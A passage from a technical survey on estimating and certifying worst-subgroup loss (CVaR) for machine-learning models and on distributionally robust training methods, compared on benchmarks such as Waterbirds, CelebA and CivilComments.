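The company could instead use ten conversations per user to pick the worst tenth of users, then measure their failure rate in new conversations. If every user's rate is 2%, this correctly gives 2%. If the failures are concentrated, only about half of the selected users belong to the badly served tenth, so the measured rate is 6.1%, which underestimates that tenth's true rate of 11%. Measuring the selected users' failure rate in the original ten conversations would overestimate it.

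### Fitting the conditional loss

The company usually knows more about a case than who the user is. It may know the request's topic, language or length, and it can pool evidence from many users whose requests share these attributes. Li and colleagues build on this idea with a procedure that predicts the conditional loss $\mu(Z)$ and then corrects for prediction errors.

The evaluator divides the data into $K$ equal parts, called folds, sets one aside, and uses the rest to fit a function $\hat\mu$ that predicts a case's loss from its attributes. The fit minimises the average squared error and can use any machine learning method. The evaluator also finds a threshold $\hat q$ that separates the highest share $\alpha$ of predicted losses from the rest. Once $\hat\mu$ is fitted, finding the threshold requires only attributes, so ungraded records can help.

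On the $m$ cases of the fold set aside, the evaluator computes

$$\hat\omega = \inf_\eta\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_i (\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta)_+\right\} + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge \hat q\}\,\big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(Z_i)\big).$$

The expression in braces, called the plug-in estimate, is the CVaR formula applied to the predictions. The last sum adds the amount by which actual losses in the predicted tail exceed the predicted ones. The evaluator repeats the steps with each fold set aside in turn and averages the $K$ results, which is called cross-fitting. This uses every case in the final estimate without evaluating predictions on the cases they were fitted to.

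If $\hat q$ cuts off exactly a share $\alpha$ of the fold, the predicted losses cancel, and $\hat\omega$ is the actual average loss in the group that $\hat\mu$ picked out. In the example with ten conversations per user, if the users' records are used as predictions and every user's true rate is 2%, the plug-in estimate is 11.7%, the correction is −9.7 points, and the result is 2%.

The correction removes errors that are proportional to the error in $\hat\mu$. Suppose every prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the true conditional loss. A case can fall on the wrong side of the threshold only if its conditional loss is within about $2\varepsilon$ of the threshold. The share of such cases is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, and so is the error from misplacing each one, so the total error is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Statisticians call such an estimator debiased.

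Because of this, the predictions can be fairly inaccurate. Li and colleagues prove that $\hat\omega$ approaches a normal distribution around the true value, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, if the largest error in $\hat\mu$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$. They estimate the variance as well and get an interval of the familiar form

$$\hat\omega \pm z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z$ is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. The theorem also requires conditional losses to vary smoothly near the threshold. It would not apply to a population in which every user has a failure rate of exactly 1% or exactly 11%.

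The direction of the remaining error matters for a safety guarantee. The group that $\hat\mu$ picks is one of the subgroups of mass $\alpha$, so its true average loss can't exceed the worst-subgroup loss. If $\hat\mu$ ranks cases badly, the estimate is too low, as in the 6.1% above, and the interval around it may lie entirely below the worst-subgroup loss. A narrow interval doesn't rule this out, since it measures only how precisely the evaluator knows the selected group's loss.

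Li and colleagues also give bounds for finite samples. One of them depends on how well $\hat\mu$ predicts losses in new data and not on the number of attributes or the size of the predictor, so it can apply even when a large neural network makes the predictions. This bound has a factor of $1/\alpha$ in front and a term that shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. Keeping that term's contribution the same with an $\alpha$ one hundredth as large would take $100^4$, or a hundred million, times as much data. The bound also includes an unspecified constant and the distance between the true conditional loss and the best function that the chosen method could fit. Since no one can observe that distance, the bound shows that the method works in principle but doesn't give a numerical margin that an issuer could put on a certificate.

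### A dispute over the threshold

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, had proposed a similar estimator for a more general problem. They let an evaluator hold the distribution of some variables fixed while others change. For example, a hospital could estimate how a diagnostic model would perform if clinicians ordered tests differently for the same patient population. The worst subgroup must then have the same mix of patients as the whole, and the threshold becomes a function of the patient's characteristics. If the evaluator holds nothing fixed, the threshold is a single number and the problem is the one Li and colleagues study.

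In that case the two estimators differ only in how they choose the threshold $\eta$. Li and colleagues minimise over $\eta$ on the held-out fold, while Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate a threshold $\hat\eta$ on the other folds and plug it in. Li and colleagues object that $\hat\eta$ is then a second estimated quantity that needs its own correction. They say that Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator does not appear to be debiased and that the proof contains important errors.

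We can check whether the threshold needs a correction. Over new data, the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues has the expected value

$$\hat\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu(Z)\ge\hat\eta\}\,(\mu(Z)-\hat\eta)\big].$$

If $\hat\mu$ is correct, the derivative of this expression with respect to the threshold is $1 - P(\mu(Z) > \hat\eta)/\alpha$, which is zero at the true quantile, so a small error in the threshold has almost no effect. Suppose conditional losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$. The true threshold is then 0.9 and the true worst-subgroup loss is 0.95. A threshold of 0.92 gives 0.952, an error of 0.002. A threshold of 0.91 gives 0.9505, an error of 0.0005, so halving the threshold error cuts the error in the result to a quarter.

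The estimator seems to be debiased when conditional losses vary smoothly, because the existing correction handles first-order errors in $\hat\mu$. Subbaswamy and colleagues define the threshold as the minimiser of the CVaR formula, so no further correction is necessary. The proof may still be faulty even if the estimator is debiased, and Subbaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have replied in print. In practice the choice of estimator matters little, because with the same predictions and threshold, Li and colleagues' estimate is never higher than Subbaswamy and colleagues', and the gap shrinks quickly as the threshold improves.

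### The certificate mass

An issuer who starts from a highest acceptable loss $\bar\ell$ instead of a group size reports the certificate mass:

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha \le \bar\ell\}.$$

Suppose the company accepts a failure rate of 5%. If all users have a rate of 2%, $\alpha^*$ is 0, because every group of users also has a rate of 2%. If a tenth of users have a rate of 11% and the rest have 1%, the worst-subgroup loss is $0.01 + 0.01/\alpha$ for $\alpha \ge 0.1$, which reaches 5% at $\alpha^* = 25\%$. Estimating $\alpha^*$ from single conversations gives 40% in both scenarios, since $0.02/0.4 = 0.05$. Using ten conversations per user also gives 40% in both, so neither estimate distinguishes the scenarios.

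Li and colleagues find $\alpha^*$ by bisection, checking at each step whether the worst-subgroup loss is acceptable. This works because that loss never rises as $\alpha$ grows. They use the plug-in estimate without the correction, so errors in the predictions directly affect the certificate. If the estimated loss is too low, $\alpha^*$ will be too small and the certificate will overstate the model's robustness. A more cautious approach is to search for the smallest $\alpha$ at which an upper confidence limit on the loss is acceptable, using a limit that holds for every $\alpha$ at once.

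The certificate can also be very sensitive to $\bar\ell$. If failures are concentrated on a tenth of the users, an acceptable failure rate of 11% gives $\alpha^* = 0$, but lowering it to 10.9% gives $\alpha^* = 10.1\%$. A tiny estimation error could cause the same jump. A plot of the estimated loss against $\alpha$ would reveal this sensitivity, because the curve is flat below $\alpha = 10\%$.

### Tests on simulated data, patients and satellite images

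Li and colleagues first test their procedure on simulated data where they can compute the true answer. Each case has five normally distributed inputs and a label of plus or minus 1. In the 5% of cases where the first input exceeds 1.645, the rule for the label reverses, so an ordinary classifier does badly on them. The first input is the only attribute, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The sample size doubles from 1,000 up to 256,000, with 40 repetitions at each size, and a method based on decision trees predicts the losses. The estimates converge to the true value of 0.647. The setting is easy, with one attribute and a large minimum mass. The results are for the plug-in estimate, so they don't measure how often the interval around the corrected estimate contains the truth.

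Earlier research had found that plain linear regression predicts warfarin doses as well on average as more complicated methods. Li and colleagues tested whether this also holds for the worst subgroups by comparing it with ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees. Linear regression did as well as the others at every group size down to 5%, so a hospital could choose the simplest model without doing worse on those subgroups. They based the 5% on the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, but 5% of 4,788 patients is only 239 people. At the case level, a tail of that size would give a 95% margin of about 16% of the maximum loss.

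The third experiment compared four neural networks that classify land use in satellite images. Li and colleagues estimated the worst-subgroup loss from 11,483 validation images taken between 2002 and 2013, with subgroups defined by the images' metadata. They then tested the same networks on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the networks had learned general image features from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, came from a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts.

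| Network | Average loss, older images | Average loss, later images | Average loss, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

An engineer choosing by average loss on the older images would have picked DenseNet IRM, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-subgroup loss, and its advantage grew as $\alpha$ shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT also did best on the later images. It was only slightly ahead of DenseNet IRM overall, but in Africa, where all four networks were least accurate, it classified 38% of the images correctly, against 31% to 33% for the others.

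The result is encouraging because the method used no later images. But it is one correct choice among four networks on one dataset, and Li and colleagues included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had already found such models robust. The error bars in the warfarin and satellite experiments show variation between 50 random runs of the procedure. An issuer would also need to know how much the figures would change with a new sample of patients or images.

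### What to publish

A certificate should state enough for a reader to work out exactly what is guaranteed. This includes where and when the cases were drawn, how loss is defined and its maximum value, which attributes define the subgroups, and which $\alpha$ or $\bar\ell$ was set beforehand. The evaluation cases must be separate from the training data, since the model may have memorised its training data. The issuer should also report the number of independent cases or users in the tail next to $\alpha$, because that number limits the precision much more than the total does.

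The main figure should be an upper confidence limit, not the best estimate. Suppose the company grades one conversation from each of 50,000 randomly chosen users and finds 1,000 failures. With pass-or-fail losses and a threshold of 0, the bound on $\mathbb{E}_P[Y]$ limits the overall failure rate to 2.16% at 95% confidence. The company can then certify, at the same confidence, that no subgroup containing at least a tenth of users has a failure rate above 21.6%. Sampling error accounts for only 1.6 points of this, so grading another 50,000 users once each would barely change the bound. To find out whether the failure rate among the worst tenth of users is 2%, 11% or 20%, the company would need longer records for each user or attributes that predict failure.

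A certificate that relies on predicted losses is more informative if it reports both the actual loss of the group that the predictions selected and the case-level bound. The first is a known loss for some group of that size, and the second is an upper limit on the loss of any such group. The corrected estimate should be grouped with the first figure unless the issuer can show that the predictions rank cases well. Next to the first figure, the issuer should also state how much data the selected group contains and how uncertain the figure is, as Mansouri does in his audits of bird photographs.

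## Training a model against its worst subgroup

A company that finds its worst-subgroup loss too high can try to lower it by changing what training minimises. Instead of the mean loss, it can minimise the formula for CVaR over the model's parameters $\theta$ and the threshold $\eta$ together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\;\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;X)-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

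This takes only a small change to ordinary training. At each step, the engineer draws a batch of cases, computes their losses, ignores those below the threshold, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the rest. The engineer also raises the threshold if more than a share $\alpha$ of the batch has losses above it, and lowers it if a smaller share does.

For a chi-square ball, Hashimoto and colleagues hold the threshold $\eta$ fixed during a training run and minimise the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$. The engineer then repeats the run with other thresholds and keeps the best model. If the loss is convex in the parameters, a binary search finds the best threshold. For neural networks, the search isn't guaranteed to find it, so the engineer has to tune $\eta$ like any other hyperparameter. A poor choice of $\eta$ gives a worse model, but the bound is still valid.

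### Small batches blur the tail

With a threshold set in advance, the gradient from a batch of any size is correct on average but noisy. If 1% of cases lie above the threshold, just over half of all batches of 64 contain none of them, and the gradient from those batches is zero.

Many implementations avoid choosing $\eta$ by sorting each batch and training on its worst share $\alpha$. This makes the gradient wrong even on average. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and batches of ten, the engineer trains on the worst case in each batch, and a batch with no case from the true worst tenth still has a worst case. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true CVaR is 0.95, and sorting gives these results:

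| Batch size | Average CVaR within a batch | Weight on cases outside the true tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.9455 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.9496 | 4% |

The error in the estimated loss is inversely proportional to the batch size, but the training weight placed on the wrong cases is inversely proportional only to the square root of the batch size. An engineer could therefore see an almost perfect loss estimate while an eighth of the weight is on the wrong cases.

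Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, describe a remedy that Levy and colleagues had proposed. It uses multilevel Monte Carlo, a way to remove bias by occasionally drawing a much larger sample. The engineer usually draws a small batch but, with a known probability, draws a large one, computes its gradient, and subtracts the average of its two halves' gradients. They divide this difference by the probability of drawing a batch of that size and add the result to a small-batch gradient. Over many steps, the gradient differences between successive batch sizes add up so that the average gradient equals that of the largest batch allowed.

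Carmon and Hausler's own method relies on the fact that losses change little when the parameters do. It computes all $N$ losses at one point, then looks for a better model only within a small ball around it. Inside that ball the worst-case weights stay close to those at the centre, so the method can sample cases by the central weights and correct for the small difference. Then it moves the ball. To get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible robust loss, the three approaches need roughly this many evaluations of single losses or their gradients, leaving out constants and logarithms:

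| Method | Evaluations for CVaR | With N = 1 million, α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pass over the data at every step | $N\epsilon^{-2}$ | 10 billion |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $\alpha^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ | 100,000 |
| Small balls | $N\epsilon^{-2/3}+\epsilon^{-2}$ | 22 million |

For a minimum mass of 10%, multilevel Monte Carlo takes far less computation than small balls. By the same rough count, small balls take less only when $\alpha$ falls below about 0.05%. For chi-square balls, where multilevel Monte Carlo needs more data, small balls take less computation once the chi-square ball covers subgroups smaller than about 2%. All these rates assume convex losses, so they don't carry over to deep networks.

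### How average-loss training can drive a minority away

The early case for this kind of training rested on what happens when a company retrains its model on the users who have stayed. Hashimoto and colleagues model this as a sequence of rounds. Group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users, a share $\nu(R_k)$ of them stays after experiencing an average loss of $R_k$, and $b_k$ new users arrive:

$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}} = \lambda_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k.$$

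The company then trains a new model on its current users. The retention function $\nu$ falls as the loss rises, and the company knows neither $\nu$ nor the groups.

One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. Half the users want the answer −1 and half want 1. The model is a single number $\theta$, the loss is the squared distance from the wanted answer, and retention is $e^{-R}$. Average-loss training picks the mean, so two equal groups get $\theta = 0$ and a loss of 1 each. Now let chance make one group larger than its equilibrium size by a small fraction $d$ and the other smaller by the same fraction. The mean moves by $d$ towards the larger group, whose loss falls to about $1-2d$. The number who stay is then proportional to

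$$(1+d)\,e^{-(1-2d)} \approx e^{-1}(1+3d).$$

The excess has grown from $d$ to $3d/e$, or about $1.10d$, and it grows by another tenth each round. The larger group's loss approaches 0, and nearly all its members stay. The smaller group's loss approaches 4, so under 2% of its users stay each round and the group consists almost entirely of newcomers.

Training against CVaR stops this process. As long as each group's share is at least $\alpha$, the worst-subgroup loss is the larger of the two group losses, and it is lowest at $\theta = 0$ whatever the groups' sizes. Both groups then have equal retention, and the imbalance shrinks to $1/e$ of its previous size each round.

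Average-loss training does not always fail this way. If retention were $e^{-2R}$, the imbalance would change by a factor of $5/e^2$, about 0.68, and die out, because so many people would leave that the equal numbers of newcomers would dominate. The general condition from Hashimoto and colleagues is that equality is unstable if helping one group hurts another enough, relative to how strongly retention depends on loss. With absolute instead of squared error, equality is unstable under any retention function, because the best single answer jumps to the larger group as soon as the groups differ in size.

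Their simulation uses a classifier in place of a single number. Two groups, each with 1,000 users, supply points in a plane. Each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round, and users leave in proportion to the error rate. One straight boundary serves both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone gives only chance accuracy on the other. Average-loss training started near the shared boundary, but random differences in who stayed tilted it towards one group, and in most runs the other group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds. A model trained on a chi-square ball, with a threshold chosen for a smallest group of 20%, kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%. In a separate test of unequal group sizes, minority accuracy was still 75% when the minority made up only 1% of the data.

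### The autocomplete test

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the method with people. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by the estimated race of the author, as a proxy for African-American and Standard American English. They mixed the dialects in five proportions, from 10% to 90% African-American English, and for each mixture trained one simple model on average loss and one on the robust loss. Each model suggested the next word from the current one.

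In each of 1,000 paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a worker retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with help from one of the ten models. The worker then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system for their own writing. Hashimoto and colleagues treated the yes-or-no answers as retention rates, interpolated between the five mixtures, and ran the equation above to see how the user groups would change over time.

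In these simulated dynamics, robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while the majority lost a little on both. A group that keeps a constant share $\nu$ of its users settles at $b/(1-\nu)$ members, so raising retention from 0.70 to 0.85 would double its long-run size.

This evidence is weaker than a field trial would provide. The experiment did not observe whether users left, and no model was trained on the users an earlier one had retained. Workers typed in an assigned dialect, which they may not speak. It is also unclear what the satisfaction score measures, because one passage in the paper's appendix identifies it with a question about how happy workers were with the paid task, while a caption points to a question about the suggestions. Under robust training, the minority ended up more satisfied than the majority. Workers'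 comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so the training loss did not quite match what people wanted.

Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the worst cases it finds may not be the people society has treated unfairly.

### Passes and failures cancel the robustness

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for classifiers, this kind of robust training can add nothing to minimizing the average failure rate. Their Theorem 1 shows that, with losses of 0 and 1 and any $f$-divergence ball, if two models both have a robust failure rate below 1, the one with the lower average failure rate also has the lower robust failure rate.

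For CVaR this follows at once from $\min(1, p/\alpha)$. For other balls, suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of cases. The worst distribution can give all failures the same weight and all successes the same weight, because evening out the weights within each set leaves the failure rate unchanged and cannot raise a convex divergence. The robust failure rate is therefore the largest $q$ that satisfies

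$$p\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right) \le \rho.$$

This condition does not depend on which cases fail. The solution $q$ grows with $p$ until $q$ reaches 1, after which all models tie.

Consider again the assistant that fails in 2% of conversations, with a rate of 11% for a tenth of its users. A rival fails in 2.5% of conversations with every user. A company that wants to protect its users would probably prefer the rival, but the measures based on single conversations all favour the first assistant:

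| | Uneven assistant | Even rival |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 2% | 2.5% |
| CVaR of single conversations (α = 0.1) | 20% | 25% |
| Chi-square bound on single conversations (r = 9) | 44% | 49% |
| CVaR of users' failure rates (α = 0.1) | 11% | 2.5% |

An engineer who picks settings by the robust failure rate will therefore pick the ones with the best average accuracy.

The 0/1 loss doesn't change smoothly with a model's parameters, so training uses a surrogate such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how confident the model is. Hu and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that robust training on common surrogates can still lead to the classifier with the best average accuracy. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and a differentiable $f$. Such a model can choose its prediction for each input separately. If it favors the less likely answer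 for some input, reversing that prediction makes the larger loss less frequent and cannot raise the robust loss. For CVaR, whose $f$ is not differentiable, the same argument shows only that some optimal model always predicts the likelier answer.

Theorem 3 covers the limited models used in practice. It applies to any differentiable model with a single numerical output, trained on finite data. Robust training gives each case a weight $h(\ell)$ that never decreases as its loss $\ell$ rises. When the weighted gradients sum to zero, the gradient of the average of $H(\ell)$ is also zero, where $H' = h$. Every stopping point of robust training is therefore also a stopping point of training on the average of a steeper loss, $H(\ell)$. Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training still aims at average accuracy and is only more sensitive to outliers.

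That conclusion holds only if cases exactly on the decision boundary still get some weight. They always do for Kullback-Leibler balls, but Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation appears to violate this condition, because the logistic loss on the boundary is $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is below their threshold of 0.95. Even when the condition is met, a steeper loss can lead a limited model to a different compromise. If no straight boundary suits everyone, the loss determines who benefits from the one chosen. The theorem is therefore consistent with the simulation, but it shows that the benefit came from the model's limits and the choice of surrogate.

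Hu and colleagues ran experiments with linear classifiers on eight datasets. They measured error under the worst shift, within a Kullback-Leibler ball, in the proportions of classes or of narrower categories within them. Robust training without categories did worse than average-loss training in nine of twelve comparisons, though some differences were small. Training against shifts in the known categories did better than average-loss training in eleven. On a letter-recognition task, it cut the error after a class shift from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised average error from 14.3% to 19.3%. The method gains by excluding most of the subgroups that single-case training is meant to protect, which is the same trade-off as choosing attributes for a certificate.

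*Boosted CVaR Classification*, the source of the earlier example with five classifiers, describes a method that needs no categories. The system chooses at random among several models for each case, so its loss is a probability of error and Theorem 1 no longer applies. To build it, one can repeatedly increase the weight of cases that the current mixture gets wrong, up to the cap of $1/\alpha$, and add a model trained on the new weights. If the company knows the probability of picking each model, it can compute the exact error probability for every labelled case. But mixing helps only where the models make different mistakes, so it does not help speakers of a dialect that all the models misunderstand.

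### Mislabelled cases

The cases with the highest losses may come from a neglected group, or they may be mislabelled. If 1% of training cases are mislabelled and all of them fall in the worst tenth by loss, they make up a tenth of the cases that CVaR training uses at $\alpha = 0.1$, and could make up all of them at $\alpha = 0.01$.

Zhai and colleagues, in *DORO*, compared robust training with average-loss training on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with 5,049 training cases. Robust training gave lower accuracy, both overall and for the worst of four demographic groups, and its accuracy jumped around from one pass over the data to the next. They then removed the 200 cases with the highest loss under an average-loss model, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, robust training was stable and accurate. When they flipped a random 20% of the remaining labels,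 performance became slightly worse with average-loss training and much worse with robust training.

The experiment with flipped labels is the more convincing of the two. Removing a fifth of the data by loss also removes correctly labelled hard cases, so the improvement alone does not prove that the removed labels were wrong.

The *DORO* method builds the removal into training. In every batch it discards a small share $\epsilon$ of cases with the very highest losses, then computes CVaR or the chi-square bound on the rest. These were the worst-group accuracies:

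| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with the worst cases discarded | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the model classifies by whether the person has blond hair, and CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic. Discarding cases helped on all three datasets, although the differences on COMPAS were under one percentage point. It also made training on CelebA more stable, but still less stable than average-loss training. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from one pass to the next was 21 points under CVaR, 17 with discarding, and 9 under average-loss training.

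On CelebA, the best share to discard was 0.5% and the best $\alpha$ was 25%, although the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data. The $\alpha$ that produces the best model can therefore be about thirty times the minimum mass the company wants to cover.

Discarding the worst cases has an obvious danger, because a small neglected group may be among them. Hashimoto and colleagues had already asked whether any method could protect unknown groups and resist outliers at once. Zhai and colleagues answer yes, with a theorem that assumes $\epsilon$ is at least the true share of outliers. It bounds the worst group's loss by three times the trimmed risk or by

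$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

whichever is larger, where $\sigma^2$ limits the average squared loss. For $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.005$ and $\sigma = 1$, the second quantity is already 2.1. The theorem supports the training method in principle, but the bound is too loose to publish as a guarantee.

### Networks that fit everything

Large networks can often fit every training case, including mislabeled ones. All training losses then approach 0, so even the worst tenth has almost no loss left to reduce, even if the model still fails badly on new cases from a minority.

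One can see in linear regression why reweighting stops mattering. Suppose there are more parameters than cases, and training starts with all parameters at 0. Each step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the input vectors:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - c\sum_i w_i\,(x_i^\top\theta - y_i)\,x_i.$$

The parameters are always a combination of the inputs, and only one such combination fits all the data exactly. Average-loss training and CVaR training therefore reach the same model if both reach zero loss, even though they update the parameters differently. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, whose gradients change direction as they learn, but the loss of signal affects them too.

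To prevent a perfect fit, engineers stop training early or penalise large parameters, and *Just Train Twice* describes such limits as necessary for reweighting methods in general. The right amount of either is hard to find without group labels. In that paper, tuning models for average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker penalties, the conditions in which the tail of high training losses disappears. A larger dataset or a harder task may leave some training losses high, so this failure depends on both the model and the data. In his 2025 thesis, Zhai warns that under distribution shift, heuristics such as reweighting samples "usually do not work as expected".

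### Comparisons on the standard benchmarks

By 2021 researchers had a common set of tests in which some feature predicts the label for most examples but misleads on a small group. In Waterbirds, most pictures show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so a model learns to rely on the background and fails on waterbirds over land, which make up about 1% of the training data. In CelebA the difficult group is blond men, also about 1%. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words correlate with contradiction but also appear where there is none. In CivilComments, mentions of a demographic group correlate with toxicity.

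*Just Train Twice* proposes a method that looks much like CVaR training. The engineer trains an ordinary model for a limited time, notes which training cases it gets wrong, and then trains a final model in which those cases count several times. The paper compares it with CVaR training and with group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss over a list of labelled groups:

| Training method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
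|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | tuning | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | tuning | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Compared with average-loss training, CVaR training raises worst-group accuracy by about 6 points, Just Train Twice by 16, and group DRO by 21, averaged over the four datasets. Most of the gain from CVaR training comes from CelebA, where it also lowers overall accuracy from 95.6% to 82.5%.

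Every method in the table, including those that train without group labels, used a validation set with group labels to choose its settings. Tuning for average accuracy instead lowered the worst-group accuracy of CVaR training to 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA, below that of average-loss training tuned with labels. Just Train Twice fell to 62.5% and 40.6%. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to select models for *DORO*, and found no satisfactory way to do without them.

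A few labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation cases. But someone must know which group to label, and a company with such labels can check that group's loss directly. These comparisons give little reason to expect an improvement for groups nobody has thought of.

CVaR and Just Train Twice differ so much because CVaR keeps changing its target. Once the model improves on the current worst cases, others take their place. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds over land in the CVaR tail varied between 1% and 10% during training, compared with 19% in the fixed list of early mistakes that Just Train Twice uses. On CelebA, with the best-performing $\alpha$, which was under 1%, the tail contained only 13% of the blond men, whereas the list of mistakes contained about 95%. *Just Train Twice* tested this explanation by refreshing the list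 during training on Waterbirds. Refreshing it every 50 passes over the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%, and refreshing it every 10 passes gave 77.1%.

The particular cases on the list hardly matter. In the paper, replacing each one with a random case from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. The early mistakes are useful because, much like attributes, they show which kinds of case the model handles poorly, whereas a constantly changing tail mixes these kinds with noise.

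Later methods guess the groups and then train as if the guesses were labels. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, list three such methods that use no group labels on the training data and reach 86% to 89% on Waterbirds and 89% to 90% on CelebA. Group DRO reaches 90.6% and 89.3% in the same comparison. Some of these methods draw their guesses from a small labelled set, so they still need some labels, though fewer.

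### Changes inside a labelled group

Group DRO lowers a group's average loss on its training cases, but this may not help a group with few such cases, because the group may look different in use. In 2025, Jo and colleagues therefore allowed two kinds of change at once. The proportions of the groups may shift in any way, and every case within a group may move a limited distance.

They measure that distance in the network's last internal layer, where similar images lie close together. They use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases must move to turn one distribution into another, because a divergence ball can only reweight cases already in the data. The permitted distance is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ for a group of $n_g$ cases, so a group of 100 may shift ten times as far as one of 10,000. In each training step, the method picks a group and draws a case from it. It then shifts the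 case's internal representation in the direction that raises the loss, increases the group's weight according to that loss, and updates the model.

To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group between training and testing. In CelebA, none of the blond men wore glasses in the training data, and all of them wore glasses in the test data. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds over land were ducks and similar waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In CMNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, Jo and colleagues rotated the smallest group's digits by 90 degrees in the test data.

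| Worst-group accuracy after the change | Waterbirds | CelebA | CMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.7% | 59.8% | 65.9% |
| Method of Jo and colleagues | 93.7% | 72.1% | 71.8% |

Without the change, the two methods are within about a point of each other on all three datasets, so the extra protection does little harm there. The gain on CelebA is large, but 72% is still far below the 90% the method achieves on the original test. Some of that gap may arise because glasses make hair colour harder for any model to judge. Jo and colleagues designed these tests to expose the weakness their method addresses, and they did not test CVaR training on them.

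Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, combine the same two kinds of change. They alter the training cases and subtract a penalty for the distance moved, because they know of no tractable way to compute the exact worst case for a neural network. Both methods need a group label on every training case, so this work strengthens protection for listed groups but leaves open how to train for unlisted ones. All the benchmarks here concern fairly small classifiers or predictors. A later section covers tail-averse fine-tuning of language models, which raises different questions.

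### Which failures reach the certificate

A held-out certificate is computed on cases the finished model has not seen, so its validity doesn't depend on how the engineer trained the model. Small-batch bias, a drifting tail or a perfect fit to the training data may make the model worse, but its losses on fresh cases will show this. The certificate can be useful even after robust training has failed, because it shows that the worst-subgroup loss has not come down.

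Hu and colleagues' Theorem 1 affects evaluation as well as training. A certificate based on whether each case passes or fails is still valid, but it cannot show whether robust training has helped a neglected group.

Wrong labels can also distort a certificate. Marking failures as successes can make the bound too low, while the opposite error only raises it. Discarding the worst cases, as *DORO* does in training, would undermine the guarantee. If losses go up to $M$, removing real failures that make up a share $\epsilon$ of the data can lower the worst subgroup's measured loss by up to $(\epsilon/\alpha)M$, which is 5% of $M$ for $\epsilon = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The issuer should instead have people check doubtful labels, including some of the apparent successes.

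When training is unstable, accuracy jumps between passes, so engineers save many versions of the model and keep the best. Zhai and colleagues saved one after each of 30 passes on CelebA. If the company chooses among 30 versions using the same cases that support its certificate, the chosen version's low loss may be partly due to luck. To stay 95% confident for all 30 at once, the company can replace $\log(1/\delta)$ in the fixed-threshold margin with $\log(30/\delta)$, which makes the margin 46% wider. It can avoid the wider margin by choosing the version on one set of cases and certifying it on another.

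## Whether the guarantee covers rare users and contexts

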